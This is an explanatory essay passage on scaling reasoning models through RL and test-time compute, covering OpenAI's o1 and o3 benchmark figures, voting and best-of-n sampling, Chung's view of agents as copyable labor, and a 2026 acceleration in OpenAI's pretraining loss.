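Some researchers are trying to remove the need for an answer key. *SARL* (2026), which calls this need a "bottleneck of verifiability", rewards the structure of a model's reasoning instead of comparing its answer with a known one. This could extend RL to questions with no agreed answer. But someone has to decide which structures to reward, which brings back the kind of built-in assumption about good thinking that Chung wanted researchers to remove.

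## Test-time compute as a second way to scale

A developer can improve a trained model's answers by letting it use more computation on each question, which researchers call test-time compute. A reasoning model usually does this by writing a longer chain of thought, since it does roughly the same amount of computation for each token.

The idea is older than o1. In Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Brown recalled that AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, spent about 30 seconds on each move and played noticeably worse than top humans if it had to move instantly. But AlphaGo's search method suited Go and would not have worked in poker. Brown was impressed that o1's way of thinking for longer worked in many subjects.

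### OpenAI's two curves

In its September 2024 research post, OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a high school math contest, against the computation used for RL. A second plot showed accuracy against the computation o1 used to think about each problem. Accuracy rose with computation in both plots. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each equal step to the right multiplies the computation by the same factor.

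A straight line on such a plot follows this formula:

accuracy = *a* + *b* × log₁₀(compute)

Suppose *b* is 10 percentage points and a model scores 40% with one unit of computation. It needs 10 units to reach 50%, 100 to reach 60% and 1,000 to reach 70%. The first ten-point gain takes 9 extra units and the last takes 900, although the line looks equally steep throughout. OpenAI put no numbers on its compute axes, so outsiders cannot work out the real value of *b*.

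Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that many people were too impressed by these plots, because exponential growth in compute is typical of brute force. It compares them with an experiment called Large Language Monkeys, in which researchers ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Those results also looked like a straight line between about 20% and 80%. The essay's author guesses that o1 does better than brute force but says that OpenAI's data provide little evidence of it. The guess has some support, because OpenAI's plots show accuracy with a single answer per problem, whereas repeated sampling works only if something can recognize the correct attempt.

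A developer also uses compute for training only once, but uses compute for thinking on every question. If a million units of extra training and one extra unit of thinking per question bring the same improvement, the extra training uses less compute in total once users have asked more than a million questions. But a developer can save extra thinking for the questions that need it.

OpenAI (2025) reported in April that it had increased both training compute and the amount of thinking by another factor of ten for o3, o1's successor, and still saw clear gains. o3 also did better than o1 at the same cost and response time, so the improvement did not come only from spending more.

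At its highest setting, an earlier version of o3 cost about $3,000 to solve a visual puzzle from the ARC-AGI benchmark that an untrained person would solve for $3, according to Forethought. The author expected AI to match that version's score of 88% at human cost within six years. The price fell much faster than that. In December 2025 ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5% at $11.64 a puzzle.

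### One long chain or many attempts

A model can use extra computation serially, in one longer chain of thought, or in parallel, in many separate attempts. Within a long chain, each step can build on the earlier ones, so the model can notice a mistake and go back. Separate attempts can run at the same time, but they cannot use results from each other, and the system then needs a way to choose among their answers.

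The best-known figures for o1 come from OpenAI's tests on AIME 2024:

| Model | Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Average score | 12% |
| o1 | One attempt per problem | 74% |
| o1 | Most common answer among 64 attempts | 83% |
| o1 | Best of 1,000 attempts according to a learned scorer | 93% |

OpenAI chose o1's answers differently for each of the three scores, so they are not points on one curve. Plotted together, they would show accuracy rising by about 5 points for each tenfold increase in attempts up to 64, and by about 8 points after that. The switch from a vote to a scorer could explain the faster rise. The scores also don't show the effect of thinking for longer, because OpenAI ran o1 at its maximum thinking setting for all three.

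The post's appendix gives slightly different numbers for GPT-4o: 9.3% with one attempt and 13.4% with a vote among 64. On either set of figures, GPT-4o with 64 attempts scores far below o1 with one, so parallel sampling could not substitute for what OpenAI had changed in o1. The comparison can't separate the effect of RL from the effect of longer chains, since o1 had both.

A vote helps when the correct answer is more common than any particular wrong one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is right on 60% of its attempts. The majority of 65 independent attempts will be right about 95% of the time. If the model is right on only 40% of attempts, the majority will be right about 5% of the time.

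Voting among 64 attempts raised o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of advanced science, only from 77.3% to 78.0%, and its score on the biology questions fell from 69.2% to 68.4%. This may be because a model that has learned a fact wrongly tends to repeat the mistake in every attempt.

OpenAI's results on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest, show how much the score can depend on which programs are submitted. A version of o1 with further training in programming wrote many candidate programs for each problem, and OpenAI submitted 50 of them. A random 50 would have scored 156 points on average. OpenAI chose them using test cases and a learned scorer and got 213. With 10,000 submissions allowed per problem, the score rose to 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, without any selection by OpenAI, because the contest's grader in effect did the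 selecting. The model could evidently write better programs than OpenAI's method selected.

### Chung's few remarks on thinking time

Chung has said very little in public about test-time compute. Wei, not Chung, describes thinking time as a "second axis" for scaling in lecture slides. Chung does not discuss the subject on his homepage, but he lists a 2025 paper there on BrowseComp, a test of web research that he developed with Wei and others. In that paper's tests, an early version of Deep Research found more of the answers when it spent more computation on browsing. Chung is one of ten authors, so the paper isn't a statement of his own views.

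The December 2024 livestream contains the most relevant remarks, but the transcript on VoiceTube does not label the speakers. One presenter introduced o1 pro mode, part of a new $200-a-month subscription, as a way to have the model "use even more compute to think even harder". A presenter also said that, in human evaluations, o1 made major mistakes about 34% less often than o1-preview and its thinking was about 50% faster. This was probably Schwarzer, because the remark leads into the speed demonstration that the closing recap credits to him. Chung apparently commented on thinking time only once during the space data center demonstration, saying that o1 needed just 10 seconds because the problem was simple.

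The 34% figure means o1 would make about 66 major mistakes for every 100 o1-preview made. "50% faster" probably means half the thinking time. In the demonstration, o1 thought for about 14 seconds before listing the Roman emperors of the second century, and o1-preview thought for about 33. That is 58% less time, close to the "60% faster" the presenter had found in earlier trials.

o1 made fewer mistakes than o1-preview while thinking less, so these figures are evidence of a better model and do not show that more thinking helps. Part of the reduction in thinking came from matching the effort to the question, since o1-preview could think for 10 seconds when a user just said hi.

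Pro mode is an example of using more test-time compute. Wei asked it to name a protein that met six criteria. Dozens of proteins might satisfy any one of them, but the model considered several candidates and reached the right one, retinoschisin, in 53 seconds. Wei said o1-preview usually got the problem wrong. The problem suits longer thinking because the model can check each candidate against the list. The presenters did not explain whether pro mode writes one longer chain of thought, makes several attempts or does both.

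### Agents as labor that can be copied

Chung said much more about AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. He gave his talk on leverage at Cornell University on May 2, 2025, according to *Cornell AI History Lecture*, an unsigned summary. The talk went online in July. Chung defined leverage as any mechanism that produces much more output from the same input. He took three kinds from the investor Naval Ravikant: human labor, capital, and code and media.

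Chung argued that agents combine labor with code. They work for their user as an employee would, and the user can copy them like software. Someone with ten agents who wants twelve can make two more copies without asking anyone's permission. Human teams are harder to enlarge, and Chung pointed out that adding one person to a group of 100 does not raise its output by 1% and can even lower it. He therefore expected small teams with agents to become more common.

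This is in effect an argument for parallel test-time compute, since running more copies takes more computation, although Chung did not call it that. Parallel compute works best when the tasks are separate. Ten copies of a model can write ten different reports, but if they all work on one hard question, they may all make the same mistake, as o1's 64 attempts seem to have done in biology.

Chung expected AI to advance science in two stages. It would first combine what specialists in different fields already know. He thought there might be many discoveries still unmade because the right experts had never worked together. Later models would produce new ideas themselves. At the time, he had heard only vague anecdotes about o3 helping scientists in this way. Anthropic's Claude edited the published transcript of the talk, so the exact wording may not be his.

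About 16 months after the lecture, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. OpenAI's proof showed that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported in September 2026, in *Why would you ruin your career?*, that about 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. That equals about a century of nonstop work for a single agent.

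The case fits Chung's picture of copied labor well. A computer could also check the proof, so OpenAI did not need a vote or an imperfect scorer to know that the agents had succeeded.

It is less clear that the agents supplied the new idea. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. The proof is correct either way, but if Buckmaster is right, the case is closer to Chung's first stage, in which AI builds on what specialists already know.

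Chung deserves credit for getting the direction right, though he gave no date and named no result that would have counted against his forecast. The forecast also covered science in general, where experiments can limit the pace of work: a biologist with 10,000 agents still has to wait for cells to grow.

### Questions that more thinking does not answer

Brown expects longer thinking to help most on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Someone solving a sudoku, for example, can try many possibilities and easily recognize the correct solution. But Brown told Sequoia Capital that someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan could think about it for two years without becoming more likely to get it right.

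Visual perception appears to be another weak spot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with perception than with text. This is probably because a chain of thought can use only what the model has already extracted from the picture. If the model misreads the hands of a clock, it can calculate correctly from that reading and still give the wrong time.

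Tools can partly get around this. OpenAI trained o3 to zoom in on images and rotate them while it reasons, which gives it a fresh look at the picture. It can also search the web, and a search for Bhutan's capital takes seconds. In both cases, the extra time helps because the model gets new information.

### Pretraining sped up too

When o1 appeared, many people saw test-time compute as a replacement for pretraining. Forethought wrote in January 2025 that larger training runs had encountered difficulties since GPT-4. Data OpenAI published in November 2026 show that pretraining later recovered strongly.

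*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the pretraining loss of the company's base models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's code. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* with a colleague at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen at a rate of about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast. If OpenAI used natural logarithms, the typical probability its models gave to the correct next token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and has grown at a rate of about 17% a year since. The faster rate is based on less than a year of data.

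Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed the figures as rare evidence from a closed laboratory. The cause of the acceleration is less certain. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong suggests that OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a base model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as two years of research coming together. If the commenter is right, the acceleration could be temporary. The commenter also guesses that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof shared its pretraining with GPT-6.2 Astra, one of OpenAI's newest models. If so, the proof depended on better pretraining as well as on 10,000 agents.

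Pretraining loss does not measure what a model gains afterward, including through RL. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when discussing Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits based partly on loss. These later gains can be large. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 for overall capability, and that much of the difference came from RL. Since o3 also thinks for much longer than GPT-4o, the comparison again combines the effects of training and thinking time.

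The wider trend also suggests that reasoning models made a large difference. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, another LessWrong writer notes that the pace of progress on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one scale, roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024. OpenAI's models accounted for the change. Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and the writer suspects that large-scale RL had the same effect there, only later. Others attribute Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents helping with the research, and the timing alone can't show which explanation is right.

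The recent jump in OpenAI's pretraining did not produce a matching jump in broad measures of capability. To explain this, METR researchers hypothesized on December 5, 2026, that models differ in how well they use large numbers of output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written news summary in Swedish. If so, a model could have excellent pretraining and still gain less than a rival from thinking for longer.
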